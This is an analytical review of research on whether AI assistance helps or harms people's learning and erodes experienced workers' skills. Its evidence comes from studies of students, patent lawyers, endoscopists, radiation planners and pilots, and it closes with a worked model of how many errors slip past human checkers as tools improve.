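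In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. It is a useful model of a tool that gives part of the answer without explaining it, though it was not generative AI.

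All three groups got faster over the session. People without the button improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those who paid more for help by 1.66 and those who paid less by 1.32. The difference between people without the button and those who paid less is only weak evidence of an effect, even by a lenient statistical test. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but those who paid less took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without the button.

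Performance with the help button also overstated what people could do alone. When Wu and colleagues used performance midway through the session to predict final performance, they overestimated people who had asked for help and underestimated those who hadn't.

The largest reported loss in an ordinary classroom comes from a study by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that students in the study who used a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades on practice problems but 17% lower grades on an exam without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints designed by teachers also got higher practice grades, and they did no worse on the exam.

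### Cover letters

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a much larger experiment on writing. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and making a text easy to navigate, and assigned them at random to three groups. One group practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that instantly applied the principles. Another practised alone, and the third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI, with copying and pasting switched off.

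The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. A day later, the gap was 0.41. The AI group had also worked less, typing about a quarter as many keystrokes and finishing slightly sooner. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% expected people to learn more by practising alone.

The next experiment compared AI with stronger alternatives. Almost 3,000 people wrote a letter, and the next day they revised it with the AI tool, with Google searches for examples and tips, or with feedback from one of 49 professional editors. The editors had 25 years of experience on average. On the final test without help, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the group that had feedback from editors and 0.46 higher than the Google group.

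In the last experiment, people who only looked at a letter that the AI had revised improved as much as those who used the tool themselves. Lira and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's examples, which showed them what abstract advice such as "less is more" means in an actual letter.

These scores measure how well a letter follows the five principles. The researchers built the tool to apply the same principles, so the AI group had seen examples of letters that would score well. As a check, the researchers showed other people pairs of letters and asked which applicant they would interview. This measure also showed a real but small benefit from practising with AI. People chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from those who had practised alone 50% of the time. In the experiment with editors, the AI group and the editors' group tied.

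### Students with a fixed amount of time

People might also learn facts with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on the topic. Staff watched them throughout. About half could use any AI tool and found ChatGPT already open on the computer, and about 70% of them used it. The others could use only ordinary sources, such as Google and Wikipedia.

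Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test immediately afterwards. They were also more likely to break the rules during that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. On a surprise test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the students who had been allowed AI still scored 3.9 points higher. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The essays they wrote without AI that day were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

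Students with AI spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more. Most asked ChatGPT to explain things, but some mainly had it write the essay. Graders rated those essays highly in the first session, but a week later, when the same students wrote without AI, they did no better than students who had never had it. Only a handful of students used ChatGPT this way, and they chose to do so themselves.

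Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 14 other experiments on learning with AI. In those experiments, AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. The harmful effects are therefore not typical of the research as a whole. But many of the experiments tested AI tutors designed for teaching, and few workers use such tools.

### Law students and customer service agents

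Four professors at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment that looks more like office work. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students first combined several legal sources, and those with AI did this faster and 50% to 70% better. All the students then wrote a legal analysis without AI, and those who had used it earlier again did better.

The professors think that AI gave those students a stronger foundation for the analysis. That is plausible, but it may have helped them only with this case, without teaching them a skill they could use on the next one. Someone who gets an excellent summary of the sources from a colleague will write a better memo even if they are no better at summarising. To find out whether the students had learned the skill, the professors would have had to give them a new set of sources.

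The most encouraging evidence from paid work comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer service agents, whose AI assistant had made them more productive. Yao reports that during outages of the assistant, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned some of the methods it had been suggesting.

The outages happened by accident during normal work, so the agents were not acting differently for a researcher, and they had used the assistant for much longer than half an hour. But agents also get faster with experience, so a comparison with their own earlier speed has to allow for that. The comparison also does not show how well they would have handled a kind of problem that the assistant had never shown them.

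### Why the results conflict

The main results fall on both sides of zero:

| What people practised | When they took the test | Effect of AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| A new programming library | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Fractions (first experiment) | Immediately | −0.45 |
| Fractions (second experiment) | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Cover letters | Immediately | +0.38 |
| Cover letters | One day later | +0.41 |
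| A technical topic | Immediately | +0.28 |
| A technical topic | One week later | +0.21 |

The findings differ partly because finished answers vary in how much a person can learn from them. A person can read a good cover letter and imitate most of what makes it good, such as its short sentences and clear layout. The answer to a fraction problem is just a number, which doesn't show how to solve the problem. Working code is in between, because it shows how to use a library but not how to find out why a program has crashed. Debugging was the skill in which the developers with AI fell furthest behind.

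If this is right, AI should harm learning most when it takes over a step that leaves no trace in the result. For example, a junior analyst can learn the structure of a memo from an AI draft, but not which facts the AI left out.

How much people lose by using AI also depends on the quality of the practice it replaces. In the cover letter experiment, people who practised alone did no better than people who didn't practise at all, probably because nobody told them what was wrong with their letters. They therefore had little to lose by using AI. The developers without AI got feedback when their programs failed, and the people doing fractions saw the correct solution after every mistake. In those cases, AI replaced practice that was already working. Handing work to AI is therefore riskier for a trainee whose manager carefully corrects every draft than for one who gets no feedback.

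In the classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the standard chatbot reduced exam grades and the hint-giving tutor didn't, which supports the common expectation that hints are better than answers. It may also matter who decides when help arrives. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes chess training in which all students got tips at key moments and some could also ask for help whenever they wanted. Those who could ask became over-reliant on it and learned less, even when they knew it was bad for them.

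But Lira and colleagues' tool gave people the whole answer straight away, and they learned from it. The two developers with the highest quiz scores also had AI write the code first, then asked questions about it. Hints seem to help mainly because they leave the learner something to do. Withholding the answer is less useful when studying it is a good way to learn.

The timing of the test explains little. In one experiment, the learning gain from AI was about as large a day later as on an immediate test. In the other, the gain shrank by almost half in a week, although the decline could be due to chance. The researchers who found the largest losses tested people only immediately. Nobody knows whether the Trio developers would have caught up the next time they used the library.

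People's goals may matter more. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, gave them lottery tickets for correct answers, and allowed those with and without AI the same amount of time. Students could stop early or browse the web, but on average those with AI spent as long learning as the others, and they used most of the time they saved on writing to read and search. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could and paid them the same regardless of how much they learned. Most offices are closer to the second study, because a worker who finishes a report early usually starts on the next one.

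### Patent lawyers after three months

The best test in a real profession so far is a trial with patent lawyers by David Autor and researchers at Google. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) sets out the plan. Two thirds of the lawyers would get a specialised AI tool, with training, to use in the trial's tasks and their daily work, while the rest would work as usual. All the lawyers would draft parts of a patent from an inventor's notes, then criticise and correct two sample drafts, once shortly after joining and again three months later. Experts who didn't know which lawyers had AI would score the results.

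The quality of lawyers' patent drafts was 0.34 standard deviations higher with AI after ten days and 0.38 higher after 90, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The study planned for up to 350 lawyers, but 133 at 11 US firms took part and 91 completed all of it.

On day 90 all the lawyers also corrected a draft without AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a post by Autor and his colleague Tanya Rodchenko, reports that senior lawyers who had used AI for three months showed better judgement on this test than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, but more of them did very well and more did badly. According to Yao, the researchers' interpretation is that some juniors learned faster with AI while others relied on it instead of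 learning.

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that seniors gained 0.45 standard deviations and that juniors, lawyers with less than seven years of experience, had improved the most when they had AI. A partner who judged the juniors by their drafts would therefore have thought they were making excellent progress. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Autor as saying that "young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence".

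However, the trial only weakly supports that warning. According to the Korean summary, only 24 juniors took the test without AI, and seven of them were in the comparison group. With so few people, chance could move the difference between the groups by almost a standard deviation either way, so the juniors may have gained as much as the seniors or lost a good deal. The split into high and low scores is equally unreliable. Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

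The result for juniors and seniors together is somewhat firmer. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter about work and education, reports that the lawyers who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher when working without it than those who hadn't used it. Three months of regular use evidently didn't make the average patent lawyer worse at correcting a draft. The result doesn't show whether the same tool can turn a beginner into a patent lawyer, because these lawyers had all learned at least the basics before they got it.

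### What carries over to other jobs

The experiments with students and online participants are good evidence that AI can affect learning, and of how, but poor evidence of how large the effect will be in a particular job. Someone paid a few dollars to solve fractions has little reason to care whether they are good at them next week. A junior accountant's career depends on their skills, so they might make more effort to understand what the AI has done. But the accountant also has deadlines and can hand work to AI every day for years, which could make a small loss of skill much larger.

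Shen and Tamkin, like Contractor and Reyes, studied people using GPT-4o in a chat window, where they had to explain what they wanted and read the reply. Newer coding agents need only a short instruction. Shen and Tamkin think that composing a question may help people understand a problem, and they expect developers to learn even less when they use agents.

Evidence from other professionals is thin but fits the idea that understanding takes time. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals who used AI at work. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the task, copied the result and checked it only briefly. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to interfere with finishing the task. If this holds more widely, the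 people with the most to learn are the least likely to use AI in a way that teaches them, and their employers may prefer this because it helps get tasks finished.

A worker can also produce something with AI without gaining or losing any skill. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background did data science with AI's help. The consultants could no longer do the work once they lost access to the AI, which the researchers compared to an exoskeleton. This is no problem for a consultant who needs one chart, but a firm that wants data scientists will have to train them another way.

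Yao studied records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. For each standard deviation increase in these signs, their improvement was lower by about 6% of the average gain.

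Users who had qualified for major contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the finals of the main university contest, a bigger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with better team scores. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select for people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising. But programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, so some finalists may have done well because of their skill rather than how they practised.

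## Whether skilled workers lose ability they already had

The students and developers in those experiments had little skill to lose. An accountant with twenty years' experience has a lot of skill, which may fade once AI does part of the work. Many experienced workers say this is happening to them, but few researchers have measured it, and most of those have studied doctors.

### What would show atrophy

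The standard for measuring atrophy is to compare how unaided skill changes, over the same months, in people who use AI and in similar people who don't:

effect of AI use = change in users' unaided skill − change in non-users' unaided skill

Suppose that accountants at one firm catch 80% of the errors in a set of test accounts. A year after getting an AI tool, they catch 74% without it. At a similar firm with no AI, the rate falls from 80% to 76% over the same year, perhaps because the second set of accounts was harder. AI use then explains only two of the six percentage points lost at the first firm. The comparison is more reliable if researchers assign the tool at random, since firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from those that don't.

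Comparing how regular users perform with AI one day and without it the next is relatively easy, but the difference doesn't measure lost skill. Trattner (2026) explains why in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, which proposes a protocol for studying people who check facts with AI. The difference shows only how much the tool helps at that moment, and a very good tool would produce a large difference even if nobody's ability had changed. Trattner would also delay the final test and use new material, to detect lasting changes rather than temporary ones.

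### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

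Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspicious growths on the doctor's video screen. Unlike the chatbots and agents that most knowledge workers use, it recognises patterns in images and doesn't generate text. The centres were taking part in a trial, and the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

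The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was installed with those from days without AI in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the AI arrived | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number performed | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
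| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the result.

None of the other differences was statistically significant. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, a drop that narrowly missed significance. The whole study found only about 90 advanced adenomas, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline in their detection.

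The study meets only half of the standard because it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate.

### What else changed that winter

The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas just because they were hurried or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have been little busier than before, since the new patients partly replaced screening appointments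 that the study didn't count. But patients from the waiting lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

The later group of patients included more men and more people under sedation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that both differences should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. But the later patients were also somewhat younger, and doctors find far fewer adenomas in people under 60. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but not fully for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

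Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also didn't record how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, doubts that the result applies to American doctors, who aim for a detection rate of 35%. The Polish doctors averaged 25.7% across both periods.

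One result in the study makes a change in patients more plausible. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was better than on AI-free days in the same months but below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials of these systems may exaggerate their benefit, because the unaided doctors used for comparison have become worse. But if fewer of the later patients had adenomas, detection would have been lower with or without AI. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is also small enough to be due to chance. Figures from a few similar hospitals without AI would have helped to decide between these explanations.

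The fall was also uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. About two thirds of the overall fall therefore came from five people. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. This could explain whose rates fell most, but it doesn't explain the fall in the average well, because doctors who had had a bad autumn should have improved by as much.

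### Lost skill or a changed habit

Osmani also doubts that three months could undo more than 27 years of experience, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the colonoscopy image when AI was marking it. A doctor used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly when working without AI.

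van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal that published the study, call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as making sure that they have seen the whole bowel. The letter's authors consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular AI-free practice and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without AI. That is sensible advice whatever the cause, but nothing in the Polish data shows that the doctors' attention went anywhere more useful.

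Doctors miss the same adenomas whether they have lost skill or have only stopped looking carefully. The bad habit should be quicker to correct, since a doctor can start looking carefully again as soon as someone points out the problem. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and say the field needs good trials to establish whether the effect is real.

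### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed about 5,000 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

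| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did measurably worse without AI at the end than at the beginning. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, so a modest loss is possible, but one as large as in Poland is unlikely.

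This study also has no group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved during the 17 months or so between their first and last phases, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. The experienced doctors weren't still learning, but the AI didn't help them find more polyps. They may have paid little attention to it, in which case they never relied on it and had no reason to get worse.

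Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right, because they measured unaided performance at different times. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A decline that lasts only while people use AI regularly would look more like a habit than a lost skill.

Results from Japan don't fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years after half of its examination rooms got AI. The doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors had. Yet in examinations without AI, those who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Doctors can improve for many other reasons over three years, so the gains could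 have masked some loss of skill.

The Japanese patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors found many more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reports 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 20 mm across, too large for AI to make much difference in finding them, so the team thinks the patients in the two groups were probably not equally ill. If so, any comparison of detection rates is harder to trust, including the encouraging one.

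In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers the evidence for deskilling too weak to establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Norwegian and Japanese results strengthen that judgement. They make it unlikely that all experienced doctors lose a fifth of their detection rate within months of getting AI, though they don't refute the Polish study.

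### A year with cancer specialists

Several papers from 2026 cite *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that early gains from AI are followed by a gradual loss of expertise. The study followed cancer specialists through the first 12 months of an AI system for planning radiation treatment at a North American hospital group with five sites. The system drafts a plan that aims enough radiation at the tumour while sparing healthy organs, and clinicians review and adjust it. This is closer to office work than colonoscopy is, because people receive a finished draft and decide whether to accept it.

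The 42 participants included 15 doctors, 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which participants described their thinking as they worked. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. After a few months, however, participants began to talk about a loss of judgement, and one experienced doctor said, "My intuition is rusting."

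Researchers directly observed one dosimetrist who used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. She was getting less practice, but they saw no errors or drop in quality at that stage, so this doesn't show that she had become worse at planning.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. The only test was an informal workshop exercise in which "a couple of" dosimetrists made a plan without AI. Ehsan and colleagues report that this took longer than it used to, but they give no times from before or after and describe no comparison group. The paper's attribution of quotes is also a little unreliable, since it quotes a physicist numbered 14 although its list of participants has only 12.

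The researchers also changed the situation they were studying. When clinicians raised concerns about relying on the system too much, the team added a panel that showed who had altered a plan and why. Participants drew comics about their relationship with the AI and helped design safeguards against skill loss. A year of such discussions could lead participants to notice a real decline that others would miss, or to blame AI for an ordinary slow day.

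The study measured how skilled people thought their abilities were changing, supported by close observation of how they worked. It is good evidence about how atrophy might begin, with people generating fewer alternatives and starting to doubt themselves when they disagree with the AI. Some participants resisted these changes. One made a plan without AI at least once a week to stay in practice, and another had the team bet a coffee on what the AI would recommend before they ran it. When a physicist argued for official practice time, an administrator replied that it would be hard to sell now that the hospital was 15% faster.

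### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and research on them gives a better idea of which skills are at risk. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots' manual control of the aircraft was largely intact, but that their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next had declined. Trattner adds that navigation and remembering procedures also suffered.

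A likely reason for the decline is that autopilots and navigation computers remove the need to think ahead. A pilot flying by hand with basic instruments has to know where the plane is and what comes next. When a computer keeps track, the flight looks the same whether the pilot follows along or lets their mind wander. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' minds wandered more with automation. Part of the decline may therefore come from pilots not paying attention at the time, rather than from forgetting how to think ahead.

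Some aviation research is less reassuring about manual skill. The reply by Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cites a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation weakens pilots' manual flying as well. How much pilots still fly by hand presumably matters.

If office work follows the aviation pattern, people who rely on AI will keep the skills that are easiest to see. A financial analyst would still write clear sentences and build a working spreadsheet, but would be slower to notice that a forecast makes no sense or to find the assumption that caused it. A routine test of writing or arithmetic would not detect this decline. This is only an analogy, and nobody has tested it on analysts.

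### How fast unused skills fade

The accountants that Lenharo described had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than ten years. By the time their firm lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to research that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues published in 2018. The loss showed in the accountants' work, so the researchers didn't have to rely on how they rated their own skills. But we can't tell from this case whether they lost those skills early or late in that period.

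Navigation is another everyday example. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. People with a poor sense of direction may use GPS more, but that would less easily explain why their memory declined faster.

These cases and the pilots' suggest that people lose steps they have to recall or work out sooner than movements they have made thousands of times. The cases involve different tasks and very different amounts of disuse, so they don't provide a rate of decline that would apply to an office job. The accounting system did the accountants' routine tasks for them, while the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. A lawyer who uses AI for one contract in three still practises on the other two, so would presumably lose the skill more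 slowly than one who never reads a contract without it.

### Writing, law, finance and software

In writing and general office work, researchers have mostly asked people about their own thinking. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This finding is about effort and doesn't establish a loss of ability, since someone who sees no need to check an email closely may still be able to do so, as Trattner also points out.

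Kosmyna and colleagues found less connectivity between brain regions when people wrote essays with a language model than when they wrote alone. Margondai and colleagues treat the result as suggestive at most, because the study had only 54 participants and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. The result is also weak evidence of atrophy because lower brain activity while using a language model doesn't show that people became worse at writing without one.

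Rani and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in ability by repeatedly testing people who checked claims with an AI over four weeks. Participants' accuracy before they got help didn't measurably improve, and their accuracy on new claims right after using the AI fell from week to week. Trattner notes that the study had no comparison group without AI, so the participants may just have become bored.

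In law, Autor and Google's trial with patent lawyers comes closest to the standard, and its result is evidence against rapid loss of skill in experienced professionals who use a specialised tool. But in the test without AI, the lawyers corrected a draft, a skill they may have been practising each time they reviewed the AI's work. The trial therefore can't show whether they would have become worse at drafting a patent from a blank page.

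The main example in finance is the accountants, whose system was not generative AI. A bank could get better evidence by having its analysts review a few reports without AI every six months, and by introducing AI in some departments a year before others.

In software, where people rely on generative AI most heavily, Margondai and colleagues found only self-reports and industry data on the code developers produce. The engineers who told Anthropic that their skills were fading may be right, but nobody had tested them before they started using Claude. Data on finished code can't show whether developers have lost skill, because the developer and the AI usually produce the code together.

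Evidence from older technology gives some reason to doubt that using AI weakens thinking in general. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. However, the same pattern would appear if people whose minds are declining stop using technology, as they may. Even if technology does protect the brain, workers could still lose a professional skill, just as an accountant can stay mentally sharp but forget how to close the books by hand.

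It is therefore too early to say whether generative AI erodes the skills of experienced office workers. Researchers also know little about whether lost skills return, which matters to the engineers who expect theirs to come back when they need them. The results for the Norwegian doctors are mildly encouraging, but most of those doctors had lost little or no skill.

Better studies of skill loss will get harder to run. Researchers need a measurement of people's skill from before they relied on AI, and many of the heaviest users already rely on it. Researchers also need participants who are willing to work without AI for a while, and METR has already struggled to find enough willing developers.

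## Whether unaided skill still matters as the tools improve

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody will need it again, and some workers expect that to happen. They see no point in lawyers keeping up their drafting skills once AI drafts better contracts than they can. Others reply that someone still has to judge whether the AI's contract is any good, which takes much of the same knowledge as writing one.

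The two sides disagree about how often the tools will be wrong in future, and about whether a person who can no longer do the work would notice the mistakes. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on how fast skills fade.

### Why supervising a tool may take skill

The argument that supervision requires skill has four steps:

1. AI tools make mistakes, and a mistake usually reads as smoothly as a correct answer.
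2. Someone therefore has to check the work before anyone relies on it.
3. Spotting a plausible mistake takes much the same knowledge as doing the work.
4. People acquire that knowledge, and keep it, by doing the work.

If all four hold, a firm that stops doing the work will slowly lose the ability to check it, which is the problem Bainbridge described for plant operators.

The first step has good support. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues in which language models mostly rated their confidence at 80% to 100%, whether or not they were right. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rate their confidence more accurately. But readers are also part of the problem. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) review how firms choose between ideas for new products. They argue that people score fluent AI text higher whatever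 the quality of the idea, and that they check less themselves when an AI recommendation comes with reasons.

The third step is much weaker, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Sumner could rely on tests to check Claude's translation of Bun. A manager who can't build a financial model may still notice that one predicts more customers than the country has people.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests for AI tax agents from a company that sells AI training data, includes the case of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if they lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told Anna that both dates would qualify, but didn't mention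 that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she took a while to find another buyer, she could lose the tax break. Nothing in the answer is false, so to notice the omission she would have to know the rule well enough to ask about the deadline.

As for the fourth step, people might keep their knowledge by reviewing work instead of producing it. The patent lawyers got better at correcting drafts after three months with AI, which is a hopeful sign. Trattner warns that someone who judges a claim correctly with AI's help may be no better at judging the next one alone, but also cites more encouraging results. Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people make decisions without making them worse at deciding unaided later. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people did better on their own after the AI's explanations compared its choice with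 an alternative than after it explained only its choice. Skill at checking may therefore depend partly on how a tool presents its answers.

### What workers say about checking

In the survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers' effort had also shifted from gathering material and writing to verifying facts and fitting the AI's answer into their own work.

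One reading is that losing a skill weakens checking because people know less about what could be wrong and feel less able to question the tool. But these are self-reports and correlations, and other readings fit them too. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. Confident people may also like to describe themselves as critical thinkers. If a tool is nearly always right about something, it also makes sense to spend less time checking it.

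Experiments provide better evidence that people check too little. Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were also affected, but less. In another study, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality for assessing CVs. Those with the better tool read the CVs less carefully and did worse than those whose tool was deliberately imperfect. So people may miss more of a tool's mistakes as the tool improves, even if they haven't lost any skill.

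### How many errors get through

The number of mistakes that reach a client depends on three things:

errors that slip through = items × error rate × share of errors missed

A hypothetical law firm uses AI to draft 100 contracts a month. One in ten has an error, and the lawyer who checks them misses 20% of the errors, so two bad contracts get through each month (100 × 10% × 20%). A few years later, the tool's error rate has fallen from 10% to 2%. The firm now drafts three times as many contracts, and the lawyer, who is out of practice and trusts the tool more, misses half of the errors, so three bad contracts get through each month (300 × 2% × 50%).

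With the better tool, the firm produces more bad contracts in total, but each client faces less risk because the share of contracts that are bad has fallen from 2% to 1%. Whether things have got worse depends on whether one cares about the total damage or the risk to each client.

Other values give different results:

| Invented case | Contracts | Error rate | Share missed | Errors that slip through |
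|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, practised checker | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Tool 5 times as accurate, practised checker | 300 | 2% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Tool 5 times as accurate, lapsed checker | 300 | 2% | 50% | 3 |
| Tool 7.5 times as accurate, lapsed checker | 300 | 1.33% | 50% | 2 |
| Tool 15 times as accurate, no checker | 300 | 0.67% | 100% | 2 |
| Tool 5 times as accurate, no checker, same volume | 100 | 2% | 100% | 2 |

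The last two rows show when the firm could stop checking altogether and be no worse off than it was at the start. In general,

improvement in accuracy needed = growth in volume ÷ share of errors the original checker missed

With three times the volume, the tool would have to become 15 times as accurate (3 ÷ 0.2) to make up for both the missing checker and the extra contracts. If the firm had kept to 100 contracts, a fivefold improvement would have been enough. If the lawyer had been a better checker and originally missed only 5% of errors, the tool would have to become 60 times as accurate at the higher volume.

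Doing no worse than before is a low bar, since the firm might still gain a lot from a skilled check. What the skill is worth each month is

items × error rate × (share missed without the skill − share missed with it) × cost of an error

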